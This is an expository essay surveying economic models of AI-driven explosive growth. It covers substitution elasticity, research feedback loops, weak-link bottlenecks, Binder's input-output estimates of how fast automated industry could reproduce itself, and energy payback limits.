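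The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two types of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any given date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite within a finite time, which is called a singularity. Automating the production of goods while technology improves at a steady rate leads to a Type I explosion, and automating research can lead to a Type II explosion.

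Let *a* be the weight in production of everything that investment can increase. Before automation *a* is about one third, and if machines can replace all labour it is 1. Suppose that machines also do the research. One per cent more capital then raises output by *a* per cent directly. It also provides 1 per cent more research effort, which raises output by a further *r* per cent in the long run. If *a* + *r* is more than 1, output rises by a larger percentage than capital did, so each round of investment is proportionally larger than the last and growth becomes a Type II explosion. With *r* at 0.32, this happens if *a* exceeds 0.68. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find, as they do in Bloom's figures, without preventing the explosion.

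Even partial automation could be enough under this formula. If machines had the same weight in research as in production, the condition would be a + a × r > 1, which requires a weight of about three quarters. Charles Jones has since marked a step in the original proof for partial automation as wrong, but he points to a correct proof by the economist Philip Trammell, so the result still holds.

The result depends heavily on the form of the equation, though. The exponents in Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α) imply that enough capital can make up for any shortage of labour. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. In this formula σ is 1. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input caps output, however much there is of the other. If σ is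 above 1, machines can produce output without any human labour.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, sorted the published models largely by this number. The table gives their main cases.

| How easily machines replace people | Other assumption | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (σ below 1) | Machines get more productive | No lasting change |
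| With difficulty (σ below 1) | The share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero | Faster but steady |
| Moderately (σ equal to 1) | Machines take over all tasks in production | Type I explosion |
| Easily (σ above 1) | No technical progress | Faster but steady |
| Easily (σ above 1) | Machines get more productive | Type I explosion |
| Easily in production, at least moderately in research | No essential natural resource runs short | Type II explosion |
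| Perfectly | Production cannot do without a fixed supply of land | No lasting change |
| Not specified | AI makes inventions easy to copy, so inventing stops paying | Slower |

In the first row, better machines alone do little if people remain the bottleneck, and the main effect is to make labour more valuable. Most measurements put σ between capital and labour below 1, so the present economy belongs in the first two rows. The table doesn't show whether AI would move it to another row, and Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities. They argue that economists have neglected the explosive cases out of habit, because the profession prefers models with constant long-run growth. For instance, Aghion and colleagues set aside the case of easy substitution in research partly because growth would explode even without further automation.

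### Three routes to 30 per cent a year

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130 per cent of its previous annual peak. Recovery from a disaster therefore doesn't count. If output fell by half and then rose by 40 per cent, it would still be 30 per cent below its old peak.

Their first reason to expect such a year is the a + r condition. They consider it fairly strong evidence because the theory behind it also explains the historical acceleration in growth and its end. But they concede that institutions may matter more than the theory implies, and that the theory has never been tested on an economy with machine workers.

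The second does without technical progress and asks only how fast people could build digital workers. Using American figures for capital and the labour force, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if

cost of one digital worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is again the share of output invested. They price the computing with an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 hardware prices, a digital worker then costs about $15,000, and an investment rate of 20 per cent is enough. Many rich countries have managed that.

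This result holds only by a small margin. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which is within the range of serious estimates, the computing for each digital worker costs $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produce. Erdil and Besiroglu expect falling prices to help, since computing gets ten times cheaper in about eight years on the trend they cite. But their figure leaves out physical bodies. If every digital worker needed an industrial robot at the price they mention, about $100,000, the required investment rate would be above 80 per cent. That is too pessimistic, because many jobs need no robot and mass production would make robots cheaper, but it shows how much the result depends on the price of a digital worker.

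Adding digital workers also differs from adding people because it doesn't add consumers. If the human population doubles, output can double with everybody consuming the same things as before. If only the number of digital workers doubles, the extra output has to go to the same consumers, who may want better things instead of more of what they have. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth significantly harder if AI cannot speed up research. But they argue that even in rich countries most people live far below the standard of the richest, so there is plenty to produce without inventing anything.

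Their third reason is that automation could cause a one-off jump in output. Even if the long-run growth rate stayed the same, output could rise so much within a few years that growth would temporarily exceed 30 per cent. They consider this the least robust of the three reasons, and the weak-link objection applies to it most directly.

### The research loop on its own

A narrower argument needs no factories or robots. Suppose that AI systems do all the work of improving AI software, on a fixed stock of computers. Whenever the software becomes twice as good at research, research goes twice as fast. But the next improvement is usually harder. Let r now stand for the return in software alone, the number of times its quality doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles once. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and the systems do that work at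 twice the speed, so

time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 × time for the last one

If r is 1, the two effects cancel and software improves at a steady exponential rate. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the one before, so progress slows. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling took six months, the formula would reach infinity in about four and a half years with r at 1.2, and in less than two years with r at 2. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a version of this condition that goes back to Aghion and colleagues, and presents it as a test of Good's intelligence explosion.

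So the outcome depends on whether the return, r, is above or below 1, and nobody has measured it well. The obvious method is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates for image-recognition software, in which efficiency doubles every 16 months or every 9. If research effort doubled once a year over the same period, r would be 0.75 on the first estimate and 1.33 on the second. In work published in 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If r is 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and if r is 3.6, it takes about 40 per cent less time.

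Past data may also overstate the return to research effort. Human researchers had more computing power every year, so some of the progress credited to their effort may have come from larger experiments. AI researchers with a fixed stock of computers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish. If the stock of computers can grow too, the loop becomes part of the wider feedback between output and research, but its speed is then limited by how quickly factories can produce more computers.

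The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the idea in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that its defenders assume a long period of accelerating improvement and offer too little evidence for such an extraordinary claim. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow part of the process can hold up the rest, and that physical limits are getting closer. He adds that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains at tasks such as chess. His best-known example is the chip industry, which came to need about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years.

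The demand for evidence is fair, but the chip example weakens the argument less than it seems to. Over those four decades, the number of transistors doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, which makes r about 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to stop a loop of this kind. This doesn't show that doubling the number of transistors, or software efficiency, makes a system twice as good at research, and Thorstad's point about linear gains is a good reason to doubt it.

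Aghion and colleagues raise a similar worry about what is left to discover. An AI system might be far better than any person at finding new ideas, but it would be searching the same pool of possible discoveries. They also argue that even unlimited intelligence would add only modestly to output if production still needed physical tasks that had not improved. To produce an output singularity, the AI would have to invent much better ways of doing those tasks, and natural laws may not allow it. Power stations, for example, can't exceed a known maximum efficiency.

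### Weak links

The same difficulty can arise anywhere in the economy. A weak link is a task that stays slow and is needed for the final product. Suppose that a product needs two equally important tasks, done in amounts x and y, and that output is their harmonic mean:

Y = 2 / (1/x + 1/y)

Suppose output is the harmonic mean of two tasks, 2/(1/x + 1/y), where x and y are the amounts of each task done. With x and y both at 1, output is 1. If a machine makes the first task ten times as productive, output rises to 1.82. If the machine becomes infinitely productive, 1/x falls to zero and output is 2. The harmonic mean corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, and a lower σ caps output at a lower level.

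Jones and Tonetti apply this to the American economy. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of output, so infinitely productive software would make the country about 2 per cent richer if σ is 0.5. If infinitely productive AI did all the cognitive work people do now, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth at their preferred σ of 0.3. Aghion and colleagues provide some historical support, pointing out that machine computation has become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while economic growth has not accelerated and may have slowed.

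These calculations hold the other tasks fixed, which leaves out something important. If machines take over one task, the people who did it can do something else. In the two-task example, the workers from the first task can join the second and double y, and output then rises to 4 instead of 2. Erdil and Besiroglu give formulas for both cases. If people keep a fraction f of all tasks and machines do the others without limit, output rises by a factor of

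(1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)) if workers stay where they are, and (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)) if they move.

The table applies the formulas to an economy in which one task in twenty still needs people.

| σ | Output if freed workers do nothing else | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 times | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |
| 0.7 | about 1,100 times | about 22,000 times |

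The top row is the worst case, in which nothing can make up for a shortage of any task. Output still rises twentyfold if workers move to the tasks that limit it, because twenty times as many people then do those tasks. If that happened within about 11 years, growth would average more than 30 per cent a year.

Twentyfold is an upper limit in that case, because it assumes that an accountant can become as good a nurse or electrician as those already in the job, and that machines can do an unlimited amount of the tasks they take over. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI added only nine times the existing effort on each task, output could rise tenfold at most, even with full automation. They also estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force. For the cognitive work in Jones and Tonetti's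 example, moving the freed workers to other tasks would raise the gain from under 20 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. A gain of that size would be enormous over two years, but over twenty it would add about 3 percentage points to annual growth.

### How long the last tasks take

The point about moving workers does not affect Jones and Tonetti's main forecasts, which come from a larger model where labour already shifts to the tasks that machines have not taken over. In this model, new ideas speed up the automation of both production and research. The process is slow because machines take a long time to get good enough at each remaining task.

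Jones and Tonetti ran the best-known model of weak links with two sets of numbers. In the first, machines improve as they have across American private business since 1950, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers do. Growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than on the old trend. In the second, AI makes machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they do in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite (a singularity) before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti regard the two runs as extremes and expect something in between.

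In the slow run, long-term growth depends on how far automation goes. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth approaches 19 per cent a year, but takes more than a century to get close. If people always keep 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent, the rate at which workers improve. If machines take every task, growth explodes. The three paths look the same for the first 75 years, so nobody could tell from decades of ordinary growth which one the economy was on.

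These historical numbers are fragile. To get them, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the amount by which machines improved faster than workers in private business falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. The paper also warns that its numbers may change, and critics have quoted figures from it that differ from those in the March 2026 version.

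Two of the critics accept much of the framework. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between economists and AI companies largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Neither the theory nor the record since 1950 can settle the timing, which depends on how soon machines can do the hard tasks, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building.

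Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. In a simple calculation with σ at 0.5 and workers not moving between tasks, automating the first 5 per cent of tasks raises output by about 5 per cent, while going from 90 to 95 per cent doubles it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) concludes from Jones's work that AI can improve very rapidly while total growth barely changes for a decade or two. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same arithmetic to argue that if machines will eventually do everything, even a steady pace of automation must end in a burst of very fast growth.

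Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives the best-known low estimate, which covers only ten years. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI will change by the average cost saving on each. He assumes that about 20 per cent of tasks are exposed to AI and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within the decade, so AI changes tasks that make up 4.6 per cent of the economy. With an average saving of about 14 per cent, productivity rises by roughly 0.66 per cent over the ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these inputs and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year.

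Acemoglu took each of his inputs from studies of early-2020s AI systems, and his multiplication has no term for faster research. This is a reasonable way to value a tool that does a known list of jobs a bit more cheaply. It is of little use for estimating the effect of machines that can do most jobs, because it assumes they will not arrive within the decade.

### Other objections and the odds

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine counterarguments and judged each "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth if AI can broadly replace human workers. They took four of the "unlikely" ones most seriously.

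Governments might restrict the training of AI or forbid its use in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the restrictions would have to hold almost everywhere for decades, while the gains from breaking them grew and the cost of training fell. They cite Britain's attempt to keep its industrial machinery and skilled workers in the country. Smugglers took machines, blueprints and workers abroad from the 1780s on, and Parliament gave up in the 1840s. Although this is only one case, and those machines were much easier to copy than an advanced chip factory, a government trying to stop explosive growth would need to enforce its restrictions far better than Britain did.

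A second possibility is that some input other than labour runs short. Growth rates rose about thirtyfold after farming began, until slower population growth halted the acceleration. Based on this one halt, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a 40 per cent chance that another bottleneck would appear before growth became ten times faster. They lower the estimate after considering land, energy and the time needed to build equipment, because none of these seems to them restrictive enough to prevent such growth. China's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year for a long period, and by 15 per cent in its best years, so they think 30 per cent with help from machines is not too far beyond experience.

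Automation might also take a long time. Ten-thousandfold growth over 80 years averages about 12 per cent a year, which is extraordinary but not explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that AI would take that long to get from its first large economic effects to full automation, and they put the slowest plausible case at 30 to 40 years. Their 2023 estimate relies on forecasts of how much computing each stage would need.

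The last of the four is about control. If firms can't rely on AI systems to do what they ask, people will have to supervise them, which adds to the tasks left to humans. Erdil and Besiroglu think this could block explosive growth if it left people with a quarter of all tasks and σ were as low as one third. Their formula still gives an eightfold rise in output in that case, so the rise would have to take more than eight years for growth not to be explosive. A preference for human nurses, teachers or chess players would also leave some tasks to people, but Erdil and Besiroglu consider it a weaker objection because they expect it to cover only 5 to 10 per cent of tasks.

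They estimate that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do most or all tasks, and they call any probability below 20 per cent unreasonably low. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, their plain-language summary, puts the odds at perhaps slightly better than even. They say Davidson's 2021 report gave 30 per cent on a similar condition. These estimates are judgements rather than model outputs.

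The nine objections are not independent. If σ is very low, regulation, supervision and a taste for human service all become serious obstacles, and if it is close to 1, none of them matters much. If each objection had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that none succeeds would be only 39 per cent if they were independent, but 90 per cent if they all succeeded or failed together. Erdil and Besiroglu use this dependence to defend their relatively high odds. It also makes those odds fragile, because a different value of σ could strengthen or weaken nearly all the objections at once, and economists have measured σ only in economies run by people.

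## How fast automated industry could reproduce itself

The results of the models in the last section depend on how easily machines can replace people. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, instead assumes that machines have replaced everyone and calculates how long factories, mines and power stations would take to duplicate themselves. In a 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he concludes that such an economy could double about once a year using American industry's existing production methods. The title refers to the rapid growth of physical output once automated factories build more automated factories.

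### From purchase records to a growth rate

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry in a year. For example, one entry shows how many dollars' worth of steel go into a dollar's worth of cars. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a shorter essay on the same work, traces the method to the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed it in the 1930s. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Binder used the American tables for 2017, the latest available, which cover about 400 industries. Companion tables record each industry's machines and buildings and how fast they wear out.

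The growth rate is easiest to see in an economy with one product. Suppose that producing a dollar of output a year uses up 50 cents of materials and requires 80 cents' worth of machines and buildings, of which 8 cents' worth wears out each year. That leaves 42 cents for new capacity. Each extra dollar of yearly output needs another 80 cents of capital, so output can grow by 0.42/0.80, or about 53% a year.

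With many products, the same accounting becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of every industry. A gives the materials each industry uses up, D the equipment it must replace and B the capital it needs, all per dollar of output, and g is the growth rate. Nothing is left over for households. Only one value of g allows every industry to have a positive size, and no economy with these methods can sustain a higher one. This is the Von Neumann growth rate, which von Neumann worked out how to calculate.

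An industry that needs a lot of capital can be the main limit on growth even if its output is small. Suppose that each dollar of annual machinery output requires 50 cents of machinery as capital, and that nothing wears out. If electricity were free, the machinery industry could grow at a rate of 1/0.5, or 2 a year. But suppose each dollar of machinery output also requires 20 cents of electricity, and each dollar of annual electricity output requires $3 of machinery in power stations. The electricity then requires another 60 cents of machinery, and the growth rate falls to 1/1.10, or about 0.91 a year. Electricity is only a sixth of this economy's output but uses more than half of its capital.

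The calculation also gives the mix of industries that grows fastest. An economy with this mix makes hardly any consumer goods. Machinery rises from 1.1 per cent of American output to 17 per cent, and construction from under 5 per cent to nearly 20.

### Robots, mines and delays

Binder adds workers to the table as two more products, robot bodies and computing. Each industry buys robot bodies and owns them as equipment, and it buys computing from data centres as a service. It needs robots in proportion to the wages it now pays for physical work, and computing in proportion to all the wages it now pays.

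He assumes that a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000. If it replaces labour worth $30 an hour and works around the clock, it does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, he assumes that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. A server with eight AI chips could then do the work of about 130 people, each working about 2,000 hours a year. Including its share of the building and power supply, the server costs about $425,000, or $3,300 per worker replaced.

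The table shows how the growth rate falls as Binder adds these and other costs. "Emergency use" means plants run day and night, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance. "Round-the-clock use" means 168 hours a week without stops, a theoretical maximum. He expects a robot economy to fall between the two.

| Costs included so far | Present working hours | Emergency use | Round-the-clock use |
|---|---|---|---|
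| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Dearer mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

These are continuous rates per year, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate. With every cost except consumption included, output doubles in 1.2 years at emergency use and in 9 months at round-the-clock use. If people consume some of the output, it doubles in about 2.2 and 1.2 years respectively. The slower of these is growth of 38 per cent a year, which is above the threshold for explosive growth. At present working hours, growth with consumption would be 26 per cent a year, just below that threshold. The comparison with the threshold is loose because Binder counts physical output. He does not convert it into GDP, since the prices of manufactured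 goods would collapse.

Rapid growth does not require very cheap machine labour, but the price of that labour matters more than Binder's essay suggests. He writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would have no significant effect on the growth rate, but in his series it lowers the rate at emergency use from 0.79 to 0.46. His pessimistic case may also not be pessimistic enough, because plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span four orders of magnitude and reach about a hundred times his central figure.

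Binder finds that higher metal prices alone would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent today, so miners have to dig up and crush more rock for each tonne of copper, but manufacturers can often use aluminium instead. Oil is a bigger problem, since cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold.

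Binder includes this by doubling the capital that all mining and drilling needs, which is meant to cover a move away from fossil fuels as well. That looks too generous. When he replaces fossil fuels completely, the rate at emergency use falls to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries, before he adds any delays. He acknowledges that four hours of storage is not enough. So the 0.59 in the table probably describes an economy that still burns a lot of coal and gas. In the essay, he puts the doubling time without fossil fuels at closer to two years than one.

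Delays raise the effective cost of construction more when the economy grows faster. If builders take a year to finish a factory and add materials steadily, the average brick sits unused for six months. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, the economy grows by a third in that time, so every dollar spent on buildings effectively costs $1.34. Binder's figures assume this six-month delay for buildings and a one-month delay for equipment. They do not require builders to match the 168 days Tesla took to build its Shanghai factory.

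For an economy with one product, the effect of a delay τ is

g = a × e^(−gτ)

where a is the growth rate without the delay. If τ is half a year and a is 1, growth is 0.70. If a rises tenfold, growth rises only to about 2.7. So better machines help less and less, and waiting time becomes the main limit.

### How much people would reinvest

To estimate consumption, Binder uses a standard formula for how much a far-sighted planner would save:

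growth rate = (λ − ρ)/η

Here λ is the Von Neumann rate, ρ is how strongly people prefer the present to the future, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. The last row of the table fits a ρ of about 10 per cent a year and an η of about 1.5. At emergency use, people would reinvest a little over half of net output.

That is much more than anyone reinvests now. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out capital. If the owners of an automated economy reinvested a fifth of its net output, it would grow at about 0.12 a year and take nearly six years to double.

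Binder thinks competition would raise reinvestment. If two countries of equal size can both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will produce more than twice as much after two years. This argument is convincing for countries in an arms race, but less so for a country with no such rival. He also argues that demand would last for some time, because giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and a tenfold increase takes between three and four doublings.

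### Other countries and the years of conversion

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using tables with only 45 industries. He excluded Ireland, where multinationals report profits earned elsewhere, and Britain, because its capital data were faulty. The other 16 average 0.54 a year. The American figure is also 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the more detailed tables. The national figures range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. French and German factories work similarly, so differences in how statisticians value capital probably explain part of that gap. The results support a doubling time of one to two years, but not a more precise estimate.

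No country is close to the mix of industries that grows fastest, so the first doubling would take longer. Suppose that investors put a fraction f of today's output into an automated sector every year, and that this sector reinvests everything it produces. It matches the whole of today's economy after

t = ln(1 + 1/f)/g

With g at 0.59, the wait is 3.7 years if f is 13 per cent, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, and 11.7 years if f is 0.1 per cent. Investing 130 times less only about triples the wait, because the automated sector's own output soon funds most of its growth.

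Binder also modelled the change for 71 American industries. Machinery and metal production can double within months, because the economy makes so little of either compared with what it would need. Electricity output grows more slowly, because it already supplies everybody and power stations tie up a lot of capital. In his model, it doubles in about four years and doubles again in another two. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

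Early in this boom, Binder expects investors to outbid households for machinery and builders, so physical goods would become more expensive at first. Idle factories would start up again, and they might employ more people than before.

### What happens to existing plant

If growth continued at 0.7 a year and nobody scrapped anything, the share of capital more than T years old would settle at e^(−0.7T). About 3 per cent of capital would then be more than five years old, compared with 86 per cent at today's growth rate of 3 per cent a year.

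A factory could become insignificant without breaking down. A mill that once made a tenth of a country's steel could still be making the same tonnage five years later but supply only 0.3 per cent of the total. Strictly speaking, it wouldn't be obsolete, because it would still do its job, and its owner would have no reason to close it while it covered its running costs.

Offices would become obsolete even if the buildings were still sound. Binder's third post in *The AI Industrial Explosion* lists things that firms buy only because they employ people, including office blocks, drivers' cabs, locker rooms, car parks and payroll services. Binder found that even recovering all the materials in unneeded buildings and equipment would speed up the conversion to automated industry by at most a few months. Most existing capital still makes things that people need, and most of the surplus is in property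 such as housing, which is of little use for building factories.

Cheap robot labour could make some older production methods more competitive than modern ones. American firms have spent decades replacing expensive workers with machines, which raises output per worker but also the capital needed per tonne of steel. This has more than halved the Von Neumann rate since 1947. If robot labour costs 8 per cent of present wages, as Binder estimates, a steel mill using 1947 methods and fifty workers may be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five.

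Fast growth also favours short-lived equipment. Suppose two machines produce the same amount each year, but one lasts 30 years and the other five. An owner who can earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere should pay up to 3.5 times as much for the durable one. If the owner can earn 70 per cent a year by building more factories, the durable machine is worth only 3 per cent more, because income that arrives after year five is worth very little today. Binder makes the same point with an economy that doubles every year. It would grow a billionfold during a 30-year machine's life, so the machine would be a negligible part of the capital stock for almost all that time.

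Some things, such as foundations that have to carry a load and power cables that have to carry a current, can't be made much flimsier. For each type of equipment, Binder asked Claude, an AI model, how far engineers could cut the capital cost by accepting a shorter life. He says that no measurements support those estimates. Combining them with the savings on offices and from better management and older methods, he arrives at a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months, before consumption. The saving on offices is the most reliable part of this estimate. Once growth stopped, an economy built this way would have to replace a large part of its equipment every few years just to stay the same size.

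### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as technology improves, which Binder's calculation leaves out. They describe three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

In the earliest stage, AI systems direct human workers, for example by using a phone camera to follow someone assembling a pump and giving them the next instruction. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a one-off, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. They multiply a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers who move to manual jobs.

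The tenfold figure looks too high. The tripling assumes that AI could bring the average firm up to the level of the top firms. But Binder cites research that attributes only about a third of the productivity differences between factories to management, research, computing and education, which AI could plausibly improve, and he finds a modest gain. The tenfold figure also assumes that there are enough machines for the extra labour. If capital has a weight of one third in production, quadrupling effective labour with the same machines multiplies output by about 2.5, not four.

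In the next stage, robots replace human workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturing, which takes about two years to produce goods worth as much as its own machines and buildings. They expect AI management to shorten this to a year or less. The second starts from a $100,000 robot that does the work of six people, each earning $40,000 a year, and so would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to one or two years to account for building the factories and the expense of hurried construction, then shorten it to about a year to account for free cognitive labour.

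They credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of output with capital, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation. Elsewhere in the note they put the initial doubling time at "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high.

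Growth would then accelerate as robots got cheaper. Forethought reports that in most industries production has to double between one and ten times before costs halve, and it settles on a range of one to five doublings for robots. If costs halve after three doublings, the growth rate doubles whenever the number of robots rises eightfold. This is hyperbolic growth with b equal to one third. If the doubling time starts at one year, the singular date is 4.3 years away. It would be 1.4 years away if costs halved after one doubling, and 7.2 years away if they halved after five.

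The experience curve greatly affects the forecast, but it is the least tested part. The industries in the data cut their costs while buying better materials, machines and software from the rest of the economy. An automated economy would have no outside suppliers whose improvements it could use, and a single component that stayed expensive could delay all the others.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things can usually reproduce faster than large ones. Davidson and Hadshar note that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and they take days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time. The animals show that complicated things can copy themselves at that speed, but not that anything so small could also build a power grid. Nobody has built a machine of this kind.

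### The energy payback limit

Binder looked for a limit on economic growth that would apply even with much better technology. Energy payback time is how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to make it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. The growth rate of an economy that runs on such panels can't exceed one divided by the payback time, even if nothing else limits growth.

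Present solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Most of their material is needed to make them last 25 years outdoors. Binder designed a minimal solar power system whose parts would last only one year, with a very thin light-absorbing layer, a protective film, batteries for the night and power lines up to 1,000 kilometres long. If producing its materials took as much energy as it does today, the system would generate the energy used to make it in 10.4 days.

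The factories that make the panels need energy too. In an economy growing at rate g, the average factory has had only a time of 1/g to earn back the energy that built it, so the burden of the factories rises with g. For this system Binder gets

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

with time measured in days. The solution is about 0.054 a day, which means doubling in 13 days. Construction delays raise this to 16 days. For versions with and without batteries and long power lines, the limit ranges from about ten days to a month, even if every step in the supply chain involves up to twelve days of transport and waiting.

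Parts of this system do not exist at scale. The thin panels are perovskite tandem cells, which stack two light-absorbing materials, and no manufacturer yet produces them in near the necessary volume. The system also needs abundant robot labour. Its panels contain iodine and caesium, and known reserves of both would run out at around 100 terawatts, roughly five times the world's present power use. Iodine can come from seawater at a higher cost, but the panels would probably need a redesign to avoid caesium.

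Even if the energy supply alone would allow the economy to double in a few weeks, other constraints could make it slower. Binder modelled an economy with present technology but without equipment meant for human workers. Making all energy free raised its maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel became the bottleneck. He considers complex products such as vehicles, robots and chips harder to analyse from first principles. The payback calculation also leaves out the land a robot economy would need and the heat it would have to get rid of.

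### What the calculation takes for granted

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder concedes much of this. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right. An input-output table for 2017 contains no information about whether it will.

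He thinks an AI system that could do every remote job could also operate a robot, because it would have mastered spatial reasoning and real-time control. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s, which shows that machines under competent control can do skilled physical work. Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500. But maintaining a blast furnace is much harder for a robot than folding laundry, and in 2025 Forethought counted fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots ever made.

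Binder's argument doesn't require full automation. Factories can build factories just as fast whether or not machines can replace doctors or babysitters. Even if people still did one industrial task in 20, the workers freed from the other tasks could support up to twentyfold growth in production, which would take about five years at his central rate. He expects that somebody would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then. His argument therefore depends on five years of work by a large number of AI systems being enough to automate them.

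Chips are the most specific challenge to the idea that a data centre industry could double every year or so. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* considers a world in which AI does all the engineering and planning but has no humanoid robots. The Dutch company ASML makes about 65 of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on chips each year, and it depends on specialised suppliers with their own limits. Customers wait 12 to 18 months for a machine, so if the economy grew at 0.59 a year, a chip maker would have to order about twice as many as it needed on the day of the order.

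Binder replies that chips are a small part of the physical capital in his model. Data centres account for about 0.5 per cent of output in the fastest-growing economy, so investors could afford to build far more chip factories than they would need if delays were shorter. He also leaves out waiting lists, since these reflect a shortage of capacity rather than production time. But he admits that he hasn't studied the chip industry in detail and that the tables could hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. His capital figures come from only about 70 broad industries, so a chip factory gets the same capital per dollar of output as electronics manufacturing in general, which probably makes chips look too easy to expand. Chips could also still limit growth despite their small share of output, because every robot needs computing and money can't immediately buy a skill that only one company has.

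The chip industry also weakens Binder's argument about regulation. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, he argues that governments could delay explosive growth but would struggle to prevent it, because their restrictions would have to hold almost everywhere. That may be true of steel and robot bodies, but the most advanced chips depend on machines from a single Dutch company. As long as they do, a few governments could slow the whole process by controlling who gets those machines.

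## What present data say about an approaching break

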